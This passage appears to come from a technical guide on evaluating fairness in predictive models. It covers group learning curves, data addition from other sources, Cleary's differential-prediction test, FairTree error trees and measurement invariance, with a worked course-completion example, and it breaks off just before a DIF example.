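The projected half-point gap needs an uncertainty interval. Group B has only 400 test cases, and retraining the model hundreds of times doesn't remove the uncertainty this causes. Even if the developer knew the exact shape of the curve, the small test set alone could make the interval extend about three points on either side of the projection.

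### What the first studies found

In their income study, Chen and colleagues used 32,561 census records and trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, without sex as an input. Men made up two-thirds of the records, yet the model's error rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for men, so data scarcity can't explain the overall gap. But the model missed a larger share of high earners among women (45%) than among men (39%).

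This gap in false negatives shrank by about 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 cases. Chen and colleagues projected from the fitted curves that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 points. For false positives, they projected a gap of about 8 points, the same as the model already had with the full training set. Men were three times as likely as women to be high earners, and differences in base rates tend to produce gaps of this kind.

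They then looked for places where new inputs might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In other occupations the rates were much closer, at 54% and 46%. These figures suggest that the inputs explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories might reduce the gap.

Their intensive-care study used the notes on 25,879 patients to predict deaths in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up about 3% of the data and white patients made up 71%. Some gaps between ethnic groups narrowed with more training data. Among cancer patients, however, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across groups, and adding data did not reliably reduce them. Chen and colleagues therefore recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead. Part of the overall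 difference probably came from base rates, since the group with the highest error also had the highest death rate (18%) and Hispanic patients had the lowest (10%).

A third study, on predicting star ratings from the text of book reviews, is the clearest case of scarcity. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.36 for those reviews and 0.22 for the rest. The fitted curves had almost identical floors, at 0.0013 and 0.0011. Floors that low are hard to believe, because they imply that a model with enough data could predict the ratings almost perfectly. Better evidence came from an experiment that needed no extrapolation. Chen and colleagues kept 1,939 reviews of men's books in the training set and increased the number of reviews of women's books from a tenth of that number until the two were equal. By then, the error for women's books was well below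 the error for men's.

### Extrapolating beyond the data

Very different curves can look the same over the range the developer has observed. The table shows group B's error under three curves that differ by less than 0.4 points up to 100 training cases.

| Training cases from group B | Floor of 5% | Floor of 10% (case 2) | Floor of 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 50 | 17.2% | 17.1% | 16.9% |
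| 100 | 15.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 400 | 11.7% | 12.5% | 13.1% |
| 10,000 | 7.6% | 10.5% | 12.1% |

No realistic test could tell these curves apart from the first 100 cases, but at 10,000 cases the model is more accurate for group B than for group A on one curve, while a two-point gap remains on another. Collecting data in stages and refitting the curves each time is therefore safer than relying on one long projection.

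*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) shows the same difficulty in census income data. The fit put the floor for women at zero, with a standard error of five points. But the part of the error that depended on the number of women in the training set fell with an exponent of only 0.018. Halving that part would take more than 10¹⁶ times as many women, so in practice it is also a floor.

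They also tested how well a pilot sample can guide data collection. From 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, they estimated which mix of genres in a new training set would minimise the larger of the model's two genre error rates. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from almost zero to 82% for a set of 40,000.

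The formula itself may be wrong, because it assumes that error always falls with more data and that each additional case helps less than the one before. According to *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, these assumptions fail more often than an earlier version of the database suggested. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examines a study of language models and finds predictable improvement on only 39% of tasks. Even when both groups' curves follow the formula exactly, they can cross twice, so a gap may close, reverse and reopen.

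### Learning carried over from the larger group

The formula for case 2 counts only training cases from group B, but a model also learns about group B from group A. Rolf and colleagues add a term for this:

error in group g = a × n_g^(−p) + c × n^(−q) + floor

where n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n is the total from all groups.

Leaving out the second term can spoil a projection. Suppose group B makes up 1% of the training data, and its error is really 0.10 + 0.2/√n_B + 3/√n. If the developer shrinks the whole training set while keeping the groups' shares the same, n is always 100 times n_B, and the formula reduces to 0.10 + 0.5/√n_B, exactly the curve in case 2. The developer would then expect 10,000 cases from group B to bring its error down to 10.5%. But if all the new cases come from group B, the total rises only from 10,000 to 19,900, and the error is

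0.10 + 0.2/√10,000 + 3/√19,900 = 12.3%

To avoid this mistake, the developer has to vary the number of cases from each group separately, as in the book-review experiment.

How much a model learns about one group from another group's data depends on the task. Rolf and colleagues predicted who would earn a certificate in online courses, a task similar to the course model's, and the total number of students mattered more in their fit than the number with the same level of education. When they classified pictures of animals and vehicles, almost all the improvement for each kind came from more pictures of that kind. In the income study, Chen and colleagues found that training a separate model for each sex increased errors for both, because neither model could learn from the other group's data.

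Developers now often take a model trained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own cases. Alloula and colleagues, in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied one group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether all or none of the fine-tuning images came from them. A skin-image model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not been fine-tuned on any from that source. Groups on which the original model did badly were no more likely than others to benefit from a larger share of the data.

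The distance between the original model's internal representations of the two groups did predict the benefit. If the model represents the groups similarly, what it learns from one applies to the other. Measuring this distance is a useful first check because a developer can do it before collecting more data, although the evidence that it causes the difference is still preliminary. Alloula and colleagues fitted straight lines because the power-law curves they tried changed too much with small changes in the data.

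### Group curves in large language models

The largest set of group learning curves comes from Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They trained 255 language models, 85 on each of three text collections, and measured how well the models predicted written English from different countries. Instead of the difference between two errors, they tracked the ratio:

error on one variety / error on US English = γ × C^Δβ

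Here C is the amount of computing used in training, γ sets the initial disparity, and Δβ shows whether the disparity grows or shrinks. Δβ is interpreted only if a bootstrap test shows that it differs significantly from zero.

The models improved on every variety, but unevenly. The gap with US English shrank for Canadian English, stayed about the same for Singaporean English, and grew for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. On one text collection, the largest models were about 5% behind US English on the Nigerian texts and 2% behind on the Singaporean ones. A developer who tested only the smallest models would have missed this difference, because those models did about equally well on both varieties.

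When Held and colleagues added training text but kept the model the same size, all varieties improved in parallel, so the ratios did not change. Only larger models shifted the disparities. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, data may not be the principal cause of such disparities. That conclusion seems too strong for these results, because the added text had the same mix of varieties as before. As models grew, the disparity tended to shrink for varieties with many English speakers online and to grow for those with few, which suggests that larger models help most where text is plentiful. Adding Nigerian text specifically might still help, and Held and colleagues propose testing this kind of remedy.

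Error ratios can also hide a shrinking gap. If errors of 15% and 10% both halve, the ratio stays at 1.5, but the gap falls from 5 points to 2.5. Because this formula has no floor, it can't describe a gap that shrinks and then stops shrinking.

### When the new data come from somewhere else

A learning curve assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. But a hospital that wants more training data has often used all its own patients and must turn to other hospitals. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) show in *The Data Addition Dilemma* that the larger sample helps, but the training data come to resemble the hospital's own patients less. Rolf and colleagues give an example from skin images. One study, whose images were all benign, had supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. Leaving it out raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

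In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested whether adding data from elsewhere helps particular ethnic groups. They used 12 US hospitals with more than 2,000 intensive-care patients each. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients, added 1,000 more patients from either the same hospital or one of the others, and tested on 400. They repeated this with three kinds of model, and with a second dataset that they divided into emergency, urgent and planned admissions.

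The effects varied by group. At one hospital, adding data from any source made the simplest model more accurate for Black and White patients but nearly always less accurate for those recorded as "Other". Adding more patients from the same hospital usually helped, but data from some other source typically helped more. Tan and colleagues tried choosing the source with the largest share of the group, the most members of the group, or the most similar patients, but none of these rules reliably predicted an improvement.

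Some of this variation is probably noise. The best of the possible sources raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points on average, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Even if adding data had no effect, the best and worst of 12 sources would differ by about 8 points if each measured change had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. In a group of 40 test patients, 2.5 points is one patient, and half the hospitals would have fewer than 40 Black patients in a test set of 400. Averaging over five rounds of testing will have reduced the noise somewhat. In the second dataset, adding emergency patients to the urgent-care model lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but the urgent-care data included only 17 Black patients, so the drop amounts to less than one person. The failure of the three rules is also weak evidence, because noise this large could hide a real relationship.

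Base rates seemed to matter more than the groups' shares. Tan and colleagues define a group's mean discrepancy as the difference, ignoring its sign, between the share of its members the model flags and the share who truly have the outcome. It limits accuracy:

accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy

In case 3, where the scores for group B were too low, the course model flags 5.5% of the group, but 20% complete the course. That 14.5-point gap limits accuracy to 85.5%, and the actual figure is 85%. In case 2 the model flags 17%, a gap of 3 points, so the limit is 97%, far above the actual 85%. A developer can make this comparison in a minute, and it shows whether a model's errors come mainly from flagging too few or too many people. Data from a hospital with a different death rate can create or correct such an imbalance.

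When added data reduced a minority group's discrepancy, the model's accuracy for that group tended to rise. This is partly because, where few patients have the outcome and the model flags hardly anyone, almost every error is a missed case, so the discrepancy nearly equals the error rate. The discrepancy is also of limited practical use for choosing data, because the developer has to train a model on each candidate source and test it on labelled patients to measure it, and could then simply compare the accuracies.

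Instead of adding data, one can recalibrate the scores to match the observed outcome rates. Tan and colleagues conclude that combining recalibration with added data gives the best results and improves the worst ones. Their figures support this for White patients, for whom the worst source lowered accuracy by 3.4 points without recalibration but raised it by 1.2 points with it. But for Black patients the largest loss grew from 4.1 points to 5.9, and for the "Other" group it grew from 3.4 to 13.0. They recalibrated on only 200 patients drawn from all groups together, most of them White at nearly every hospital, so the correction may have improved accuracy for White patients while reducing it for everyone else.

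## Testing whether the same score predicts the same outcome in each group

In case 3, the course model ranked the people in group B well but scored them all too low. The developer could raise their scores, which would be faster and more certain to work than adding training data. To test for this problem, the evaluator takes people from different groups who got the same score and checks whether their outcomes were the same on average.

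### Cleary's test

Psychologists usually do this with a method from the 1968 version of Cleary's study of the SAT. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, set it out as a comparison of three regressions:

common line: Y = b₀ + b₁X
separate intercepts: Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G
separate lines: Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃XG

Y is the outcome, X is the score, and G is 1 for people in group B and 0 for people in group A, so b₂ raises or lowers group B's line and b₃ changes its slope. Each regression adds a term to the one before, so the evaluator can test whether the new term improves the fit by more than chance would. Comparing the separate lines with the common line tests for any differential prediction. Comparing the separate lines with the separate intercepts tests whether the slopes differ, and comparing the separate intercepts with the common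 line tests whether the intercepts differ.

Suppose an entrance test predicts the final mark on a course, with both scored out of 100. In group A, the average mark is 30 + 0.6 × score. The table shows two ways group B might differ, with an average mark of either 24 + 0.6 × score or 20 + 0.8 × score.

| Entrance score | Average mark, group A | Group B with a lower intercept | Group B with a steeper slope |
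|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 48 | 42 | 44 |
| 50 | 60 | 54 | 60 |
| 80 | 78 | 72 | 84 |

A college that wants an expected mark of at least 60 and uses group A's line will admit people who score 50 or more. If group B has the lower intercept, its members who score 50 will average a mark of only 54, so the common cut-off favours them. They would need a score of 60 to have an expected mark of 60.

A difference in slope can disadvantage a group at one cut-off but not at another. If group B has the steeper slope, a cut-off of 50 treats the groups alike. But a more selective college that wants an expected mark of 78 will set its cut-off at 80, and will turn away people from group B who scored between 72.5 and 80, even though they would have averaged 78 or more.

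The coefficient b₂ is easy to misread when the slopes differ. It is the difference between the lines at a score of zero, here −10, but nobody with a score near zero would be admitted. The difference at the cut-off, reported with an interval, is more useful.

### The counterpart for a classifier

When the outcome is yes or no, the average outcome at a given score is the share of people with that score who have the outcome. Cleary's test checks whether this share is the same in both groups. Calibration within groups is stricter, because the share must also equal the score. If half of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group complete the course, the model passes Cleary's test at that score but is badly calibrated there.

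The quickest check is to compare each group's average score with its base rate. If the two differ, the scores are too high or too low overall. The averages and base rates can match even when the high scores are too high and the low scores too low, so the evaluator should also sort people into bands by score and compare each band's average score with its observed rate.

In a small group, each score band contains very few people. Among 40 people with a score of 0.3, the observed rate will differ from 30% by about 6 percentage points on average, just by chance. With 1,000 people, the average difference is about 1 point. Summary measures that average these differences over all the bands therefore make small groups look worse calibrated than large ones, even if the model is perfectly calibrated for everyone.

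A regression uses the data more efficiently. The natural version for a yes-or-no outcome works with log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits this line in each group:

log-odds of the outcome = a + c × log-odds of the score

If the model is calibrated for the group, a is 0 and c is 1. When c is 1 and a is positive, every score is too low. When c is below 1, the scores are too extreme, so people with very high scores have the outcome less often than predicted and people with very low scores have it more often.

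Developers sometimes train a model under a constraint meant to make its decisions fairer, such as a limit on the difference in selection rates between groups. Zhang et al. (2023) point out that researchers have paid little attention to whether the resulting scores show differential prediction. This worry is reasonable because a constraint that raises one group's scores without regard to outcomes will change what those scores predict.

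### How measurement error moves the lines

A test can fail Cleary's comparison even though the trait it measures predicts the outcome equally well in both groups. Suppose that each score is the sum of a trait and a random error:

X = T + E

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores within a group that comes from the trait, T, and here it is 0.8. The outcome rises by one unit for each unit of T for everyone. The groups differ only in their average T, which is 1 in group A and 0 in group B.

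Now take one person from each group, both with a score of 0.5. The person from group A scored below the group's average, so bad luck on the day probably explains part of the result. The person from group B scored above average and was probably a little lucky. The best estimate of each person's trait lies between the score and the group's average:

group A: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6
group B: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4

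The same calculation at any other score also gives a difference of 0.2. The lines are parallel, and their intercepts differ by

trait slope × (1 − reliability) × difference in trait means = 1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

A common line fitted to both groups runs between their separate lines, so it overpredicts for the lower-scoring group, B. If 80% of the people are in group A, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the common line overpredicts for group B by 0.14 on average and underpredicts for group A by 0.03.

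Aguinis and colleagues treat a significant intercept difference of this kind as a false alarm. They calculate how often it would occur when the correlation between trait and outcome is 0.5, the reliability is 0.8, a fifth of the people belong to the minority, and the groups' means are a standard deviation apart. Instead of the nominal 5%, the rate is 12% with 250 people and 46% with 1,500. It rises with the sample because the difference between the lines is real at the level of scores. Anyone who selects people with the common line will in fact overpredict for group B. The false step is to infer that the trait predicts differently, or that group B receives favourable treatment in some deeper sense. (Roger Millsap proved a more general conflict of this kind between equal measurement and equal prediction.)

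*Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (Aguinis and Culpepper, 2024) extends the algebra to other causes. The slope for observed scores is roughly the trait slope multiplied by the reliability, so if reliability is 0.8 in one group and 0.7 in the other, the slopes will differ by about a tenth of the trait slope. Leaving a variable out of the regression can also shift the lines. For example, grades average 3.36 in education courses and 2.78 in chemistry, so a group that chooses chemistry more often will earn lower grades than equally able students who choose it less often. Extra tutoring that a college gives to only one group can raise that group's grades.

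A failed Cleary test can have many causes, so it does not establish that the test being evaluated is at fault. Meade and Tonidandel (2010) make this argument against their own profession's reliance on the method in *Not Seeing Clearly With Cleary*. They add that removing differential prediction may be impossible in some cases and undesirable in others.

### Range restriction and the power to detect slopes

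Occupational psychologists had reached a firm consensus that, for hiring tests, slopes rarely differed between ethnic groups and that, where intercepts differed, the common line usually overpredicted for the minority. Aguinis and colleagues then argued that the method itself could have produced this pattern.

They simulated 3,185,000 combinations of conditions, with 5,000 samples for each. They varied the size of the true differences in intercept and slope, the number of people (100 to 1,000), the minority's share, the distance between the groups' average scores, the reliability of the test and of the outcome, and the degree of range restriction. Range restriction means that the data cover only part of the range of scores, usually because an employer or college knows the later performance of only the people it accepted.

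When the slopes truly differed, Cleary's test detected the difference 56% of the time on average. The slope effect's measured share of the variance in outcomes was only 16% of its true size, while the intercept effect was overestimated by 69%. In conditions typical of general ability tests, the test had a 14% chance of detecting a slope effect that accounted for 1% of the variance, and a 39% chance of detecting one that accounted for 4%. Real studies were often smaller than the simulated ones. In a review of 406 validation studies from 1954 to 1969, the median sample was 68 people.

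Range restriction explains much of this. If the college in the earlier example, where group B has the steeper line, admits only people who score 70 or more, group B's average mark is higher at every admitted score, by 4 points at a score of 70 and by 10 at 100. Because marks vary a lot from person to person, the change from 4 to 10 is hard to detect, while the average difference of about 7 points is easy to detect. The college will probably conclude that the intercepts differ and the slopes do not, although the lines cross at a score of 50.

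This mechanism contributes more to the exaggerated intercepts than measurement error does. In one set of conditions, the groups had equal average scores, so measurement error could not have separated their regression lines. Even so, an intercept effect that truly accounted for 3% of the variance appeared to account for 7% to 10%. In a second simulation, the true intercepts were equal. The false alarm rate never exceeded 8% when the slopes were also equal and the test was fairly reliable, but it reached 82% when the slopes differed and range restriction was severe. The criticism of past findings about intercepts therefore depends heavily on slope differences being common, which the data had not shown.

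The conflation arises in comparing separate intercepts with a common line, because neither regression lets the slopes differ. The regression with a separate line for each group does not have this flaw. *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2016) explains that range restriction leaves that regression's coefficients unbiased if the true relationships are straight lines and selection depended only on the scores in the regression. The second condition may fail if the college also used interviews. Applicants with low scores would then have got in only if they interviewed well, and they might do better than their scores suggest.

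### How weak was a study of 18,000 workers?

Rotundo and Sackett compared 17,020 White and 1,212 African American workers and found no difference in slopes. They suspected that a study of this size had reasonably high power, but Aguinis and colleagues estimated it at 10% in their 2010 study.

The size of the smaller group limits statistical power. The test scores also predicted supervisors' ratings very weakly, with correlations of only 0.15 for White workers and 0.10 for African American workers.

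But Aguinis and colleagues calculated the 10% figure afterwards from the observed difference, which makes it little more than a restated p-value. They also allowed for unreliable ratings and range restriction, using assumed values for both, although the observed correlations presumably already reflected these problems. Leaving out that allowance raises the figure to about 16%.

The minimum detectable difference in slope is more useful. Calculated from the published correlations and standard deviations, it is about 0.10 rating points per unit of test score, compared with a slope of 0.16 for White workers. Rotundo and Sackett could reliably have detected a difference only if the other group's slope was larger or smaller than this by nearly two-thirds or more. Aguinis and colleagues were right that the study could not rule out differences large enough to matter in practice.

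In a second comparison, with 6,296 African American workers, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.14, and the reported power was 5%. Power this low is unavoidable when the difference is so close to zero, and it is a poor indicator of the study's quality.

Aguinis and colleagues also argue that small differences between lines can affect many people. In the first comparison, they estimate that hiring by a common line would wrongly reject about 250 of the 1,212 African American workers. The number is large because the lines are nearly flat, so a small change in predicted performance moves the cut-off past many people. Those affected have predicted performance close to the required level on either line, probably within a tenth of a standard deviation. In the second comparison, the common line would wrongly accept about 1,134 African American workers.

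### The dispute over real data

Simulations show what could have happened, but finding actual slope differences takes a large data set. In *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*, Mattern and Patterson (2013) used records on more than 475,000 students to see how well SAT scores and school grades together predicted first-year college grades. Differences in intercept accounted for 0.4% to 3.2% of the variance in grades, and differences in slope for 0.1% to 1.3%, depending on the groups compared and the corrections applied. The predictions were consistently too high for Black and Hispanic students and too low for women. Mattern and Patterson worked for the College Board, which runs the SAT, but they published enough of the data for others to check their results.

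Aguinis and colleagues reproduced the main figures in 2016. On a grade scale from 0 to 4, Black students earned on average 0.19 points less than White students with the same scores and school grades. Hispanic students earned 0.10 points less than comparable White students, and women earned 0.15 points more than comparable men. Aguinis and colleagues disputed whether these averages apply everywhere. The differences between the groups' prediction lines varied in size and direction across 176 colleges, and at many colleges the prediction for a group was off by as much as a quarter of a point.

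Some of that variation is noise. The samples included about 120 Black students on average and sometimes as few as 15. If actual grades typically differ from predicted ones by 0.6 points, the average error for 15 students has a standard error of 0.15. Aguinis and colleagues found that variation remained after they allowed for sample size, range restriction and differences in the groups' make-up. They had no reliability figures for individual colleges, so they could not allow for differences in reliability.

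Other papers defended the older conclusion. *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research* (Berry and Zhao, 2015) responded to the 2010 critique and concluded that ability tests still overpredict the job performance of African Americans. *On the Quantification and Generalizability of Differential Prediction in Selection Systems* (Dahlke, 2019) presented four studies as a refutation of the 2010 and 2016 papers, including evidence that the pattern generalises across colleges. *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (Dahlke and Sackett, 2022) measured the standardised distance between two groups' regression lines and again found small differences, mostly overprediction for minorities. Sackett has been a consultant to the College Board, which funded that paper.

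Research on Hispanic job applicants shows how much can depend on corrections. According to Aguinis and Culpepper, Berry and three colleagues concluded in 2020 that ability tests often underpredict these applicants' performance. Sackett, Zhang and Berry himself later reached the opposite conclusion. The arithmetic behind both is simple. If scores and performance are in standard deviation units, and the prediction comes from the majority's line, then

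overprediction for the minority = performance gap − correlation × score gap

If the performance gap is 0.25, the score gap is 0.8 and the correlation is 0.25, the line predicts a performance gap of 0.20 and so overpredicts for the minority by 0.05. If a correction for range restriction raises the correlation to 0.40 and changes nothing else, the predicted gap becomes 0.32, and the line underpredicts by 0.07. Much of the argument was about whether to correct the score gap as well in studies that tested people already in the job. Critics of the later paper argued that such people are rarely a random selection of applicants, and its defenders replied that the information needed for a correction is usually missing.

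Aguinis and Culpepper returned to the college data in 2024 with a different method. They compared Cleary's three regressions using the Akaike information criterion, which favors a close fit but penalizes each extra coefficient. The regression with separate lines for each group scored best in all 247 samples comparing Black and White students and all 264 comparing Latinx and White students. They take this as evidence that both slopes and intercepts differ.

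A result this uniform is hard to believe. If the slopes were equal, separate lines would still score better on the criterion in about 16% of samples by chance. For them to score better in every sample, including those with very few Black students, the slopes would have to differ greatly at every college. Yet the 2016 analysis of the same data found only small average differences in the SAT slopes between ethnic groups, and in Aguinis and Culpepper's own simulations, the simpler regression often scored better in samples of 1,000 people when slope differences were small. The calculation needs rechecking before anyone relies on it.

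Despite the tone of the exchange, both sides find that a common line overpredicts the college grades of Black and Hispanic students on average. Measurement error explains part of this, but apparently not most of it. Aguinis and Culpepper cite a 2019 study in which nearly a quarter of the significant intercept differences lost their significance after the researchers modelled errors in the test scores, while about three-quarters stayed significant. The open questions are how much the lines vary from place to place and whether slope differences are large enough to matter. An evaluator testing a particular model can't settle either question from the literature and needs to estimate the lines on local data.

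### Separating a shift in errors from a wider spread

Cleary's test requires the evaluator to name the groups in advance. *FairTree* adapts a method that psychologists use to find where a test stops working the same way for different people, and applies it to a machine learning model's errors. It can search along a continuous attribute such as age without dividing people into bands, and it tests separately for a shift in the errors and a change in their spread.

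The test for a shift starts by sorting people by the attribute, say from youngest to oldest. Each person's error is the prediction minus the outcome. The method subtracts the average error from each of these and keeps a running total. After k people out of n, the statistic is

W = (sum of the first k errors, each minus the average error) / (s × √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the errors. If the model is equally accurate at all ages, the total wanders around zero. If it scores young people too low, the total falls steadily through the younger ages and climbs back through the older ones. A largest distance from zero of more than 1.36 is significant at the 5% level, and the age at which it occurs is the best estimate of where the errors change.

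The second test repeats this with squared errors to detect a change in spread. If the first test found a shift, the method first subtracts the average error on each side of the break, so that the shift is not counted as extra spread. It can then split the data at the break and search each part again, producing a tree of subgroups.

In simulations with 500 essays and two equal groups, the method correctly identified a shift alone in 89% of data sets and a change in spread alone in 83%. It detected both in 80% of the data sets that had both, and neither in 96% of those that had neither. It was less accurate when attributes were correlated. In one simulation, a model gave lower scores to essays on a particular topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The method always detected a problem but identified the right attribute in only 66% of data sets.

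It is also weak for small groups. With a shift of a quarter of a mark, it detected the problem in 91% of data sets when the affected group had 100 of the 500 essays, but in only 32% when it had 50. The formula explains why. When the attribute simply divides people into two groups, the running total at the boundary between them is about

(difference in standard errors) × √(f × (1 − f))

where f is the smaller group's share. For two equal groups the multiplier is 0.5. Group B makes up 4% of the people who took the course model's test, so its multiplier is 0.19, and a difference of five standard errors contributes only about 1 to a statistic that has to reach 1.36. For groups known in advance, the evaluator should compare the average errors directly and keep this method for attributes such as age, where the position of the break is unknown.

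Interpreting the spread is a bigger difficulty. *FairTree* suggests that a shift may call for a change to the model, while a wider spread often signals too little data, or poor data, on the group. But errors also spread more widely when the inputs are less informative, and for yes-or-no outcomes the spread also depends on the base rate, so an evaluator can't use spread alone to separate bias from scarcity.

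For example, an experiment on the census income data added 0.35 to the predicted chance of earning over $50,000 for everyone under 25. This is a pure shift, but the method also reported a change in spread. *FairTree* attributes this to the large sample, in which even minor deviations are significant. Base rates probably also contributed, because few people under 25 earn that much, so the model's errors for them would vary less than for older people even without the shift.

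### Both tests on the course model

The counts given for the three versions of group B are enough to estimate the results of these tests. The estimate assumes, as before, that scores in each group follow two bell curves of equal spread. It also assumes that the model is calibrated for group A.

| | Average score | Base rate | Completion rate of people scored 0.3 | Slope (c) | Standard deviation of errors |
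|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 20% | 30% | 1 | 0.27 |
| Group B, case 1: more completers | 31% | 40% | 53% | 1 | 0.32 |
| Group B, case 2: scarce in training | 20% | 20% | 30% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Group B, case 3: scores too low | 7% | 20% | 82% | 0.97 | 0.32 |

Case 3 is easy to detect because the average score is 13 points below the base rate, which is about eight standard errors with 400 people. The slope is close to 1, so the true odds of completing are around ten times the predicted odds across the whole range of scores.

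In case 2 the average score matches the base rate, and 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 complete the course. But the slope is 0.72 instead of 1, and only 79% of the people with a score of 0.9 complete the course, so the model is more confident about group B than its limited training justifies. With 400 people the standard error of the slope is about 0.08, small enough to distinguish 0.72 from 1. With 100 people it would be about 0.17, and the evaluator could easily miss the difference.

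Scarcity may not produce even this sign. A model that had learned little about group B might give its members cautious but perfectly calibrated scores. Its sensitivity would then be about 50% and its specificity about 94%, which would be hard to distinguish from the 55% and 92.5% in case 2 with a sample of 400 people. Cleary's test would detect no problem, although the model would still classify only 85% of the group correctly.

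The spread of the errors does not distinguish the three cases. It is wider in group B than in group A by nearly the same amount in each, because all three cases have the same accuracy. In case 1, where the training data did not cause the accuracy gap, an evaluator who took the wider spread as a sign of scarcity would have the developer collect data needlessly. In case 2, group B is so small that the running-total test would miss the wider spread about four times in five, whereas a direct comparison of squared errors would detect it almost nine times in ten.

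The average error does not distinguish case 1 from case 3 either, because the scores are too low in both, but sensitivity and specificity do distinguish them.

As a further check, the evaluator can recalibrate the scores by using half of group B's results to estimate a and c, correcting the scores with those estimates, and measuring accuracy on the other half with the same threshold. On average, this would raise accuracy from 85% to just under 90% in case 3, which closes almost the whole gap, and to about 86% in case 1. In case 2 accuracy would stay at about 85%, because correcting the scores doesn't make the model better at ranking people.

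## Testing whether test items measure the same thing in each group

Comparing scores with outcomes can miss a flaw in the test. If an entrance test and the course exams both use language that one group finds hard, the test may predict that group's marks well while understating what its members know. Psychologists look for such flaws by comparing the parts of a test with one another. If a question is much harder for a group than the group's other answers suggest, it may be measuring something besides the intended trait.

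### What measurement invariance requires

A test has measurement invariance if people who are alike in the trait it measures have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group:

P(X = x | T = t, G = g) = P(X = x | T = t), for every score x, trait level t and group g

Here X is the score, T is the trait and G is the group. Wicherts and Dolan (2010) point out in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis* that the groups can still have different average scores, because they may differ in the trait itself. Measurement invariance compares the scores of people with the same level of the trait, whereas calibration compares the outcomes of people with the same score.

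Nobody can observe T directly, so researchers infer it from several measures that should all reflect it, such as the subtests of an intelligence test. Confirmatory factor analysis assumes that a person's score on subtest i is

Xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢT + eᵢ

The intercept τ is the expected score of someone whose trait level is zero. The loading λ is how many points each extra unit of the trait adds. The residual e covers everything else, including luck and skills that only this subtest requires. Researchers fit this model to both groups at once. They then require more of its quantities to be equal across the groups, step by step, and check each time whether the fit gets clearly worse.

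| Level of invariance | What must be equal across groups | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which subtests reflect which trait | The structure of the test, but not scores |
| Metric (weak) | Also the loadings | How strongly the trait goes with other things in each group |
| Scalar (strong) | Also the intercepts | The groups' average trait levels |
| Strict | Also the residual variances | Individual scores, including who passes a cut-off |

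Equal loadings mean that an extra unit of the trait adds the same number of points in both groups. According to *The latent structure of depressive symptoms*, this is enough to compare correlations between traits, but comparing average trait levels also requires equal intercepts. Otherwise, one group might score a fixed number of points lower than the other at every trait level.

Residual variances matter when someone uses the test to select people. Suppose two people from different groups both have an expected score of 60, and the pass mark is 70. If scores vary around the expected value with a standard deviation of 5 points in one group and 10 in the other, the person from the group with the smaller standard deviation has a 2% chance of passing and the other person has a 16% chance. For this kind of reason, Meredith (1993) argued in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial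 Invariance* that fairness in hiring and admissions requires strict invariance.

### Equal loadings, unequal intercepts

Comparing the gaps between groups across subtests can reveal intercept differences. If three subtests have loadings of 10, 8 and 5, and group B averages half a unit lower on the trait, group B should score 5, 4 and 2.5 points lower. If the gaps are instead 5, 4 and 8.5 points, the trait difference accounts for only 2.5 points of the last gap, and the other 6 come from a lower intercept for group B on the third subtest.

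Researchers often don't compare intercepts when they test for invariance. Wicherts reviewed 110 studies from 2005 that used factor analysis for this test and found that only 27 had done so. Of the 69 that concluded their measure was invariant, 16 could rule out intercept differences.

Wicherts and Dolan show what this can hide by reanalysing data from the RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues had compared children of immigrants with Dutch majority children and concluded that the test had little bias, because they found equal loadings, little DIF, and only slight differences in how the test predicted school grades. Wicherts and Dolan also compared the intercepts, using the seven-year-olds, 131 of Moroccan or Turkish descent and 196 from the majority.

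Three of the twelve subtests had lower intercepts for the minority children. The largest difference was in a vocabulary subtest, where the groups' averages were 2.26 standard deviations apart. The shared ability could explain that gap only if the subtest's loading were about twice those of the two other subtests that measure the same ability, but its loading was the smallest of the three. Together, the lower intercepts reduced the minority children's scores by 13.8 points, or about 7 IQ points. Dutch authorities used IQ cut-offs such as 70 and 85 to place children in special education, so an error of this size could change a child's placement.

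The 7-point figure assumes that the other nine subtests are unbiased. It also depends on the purpose of the test. The vocabulary subtest was biased as a measure of general ability, but it measured vocabulary correctly if the minority children really knew fewer Dutch words.

### Comparing single questions

Differential item functioning (DIF) applies the same idea to one question. A question has DIF if people with equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. The Mantel-Haenszel method approximates equal ability by sorting people into bands by their total score and comparing the groups within each band. Suppose these are the results for one question:

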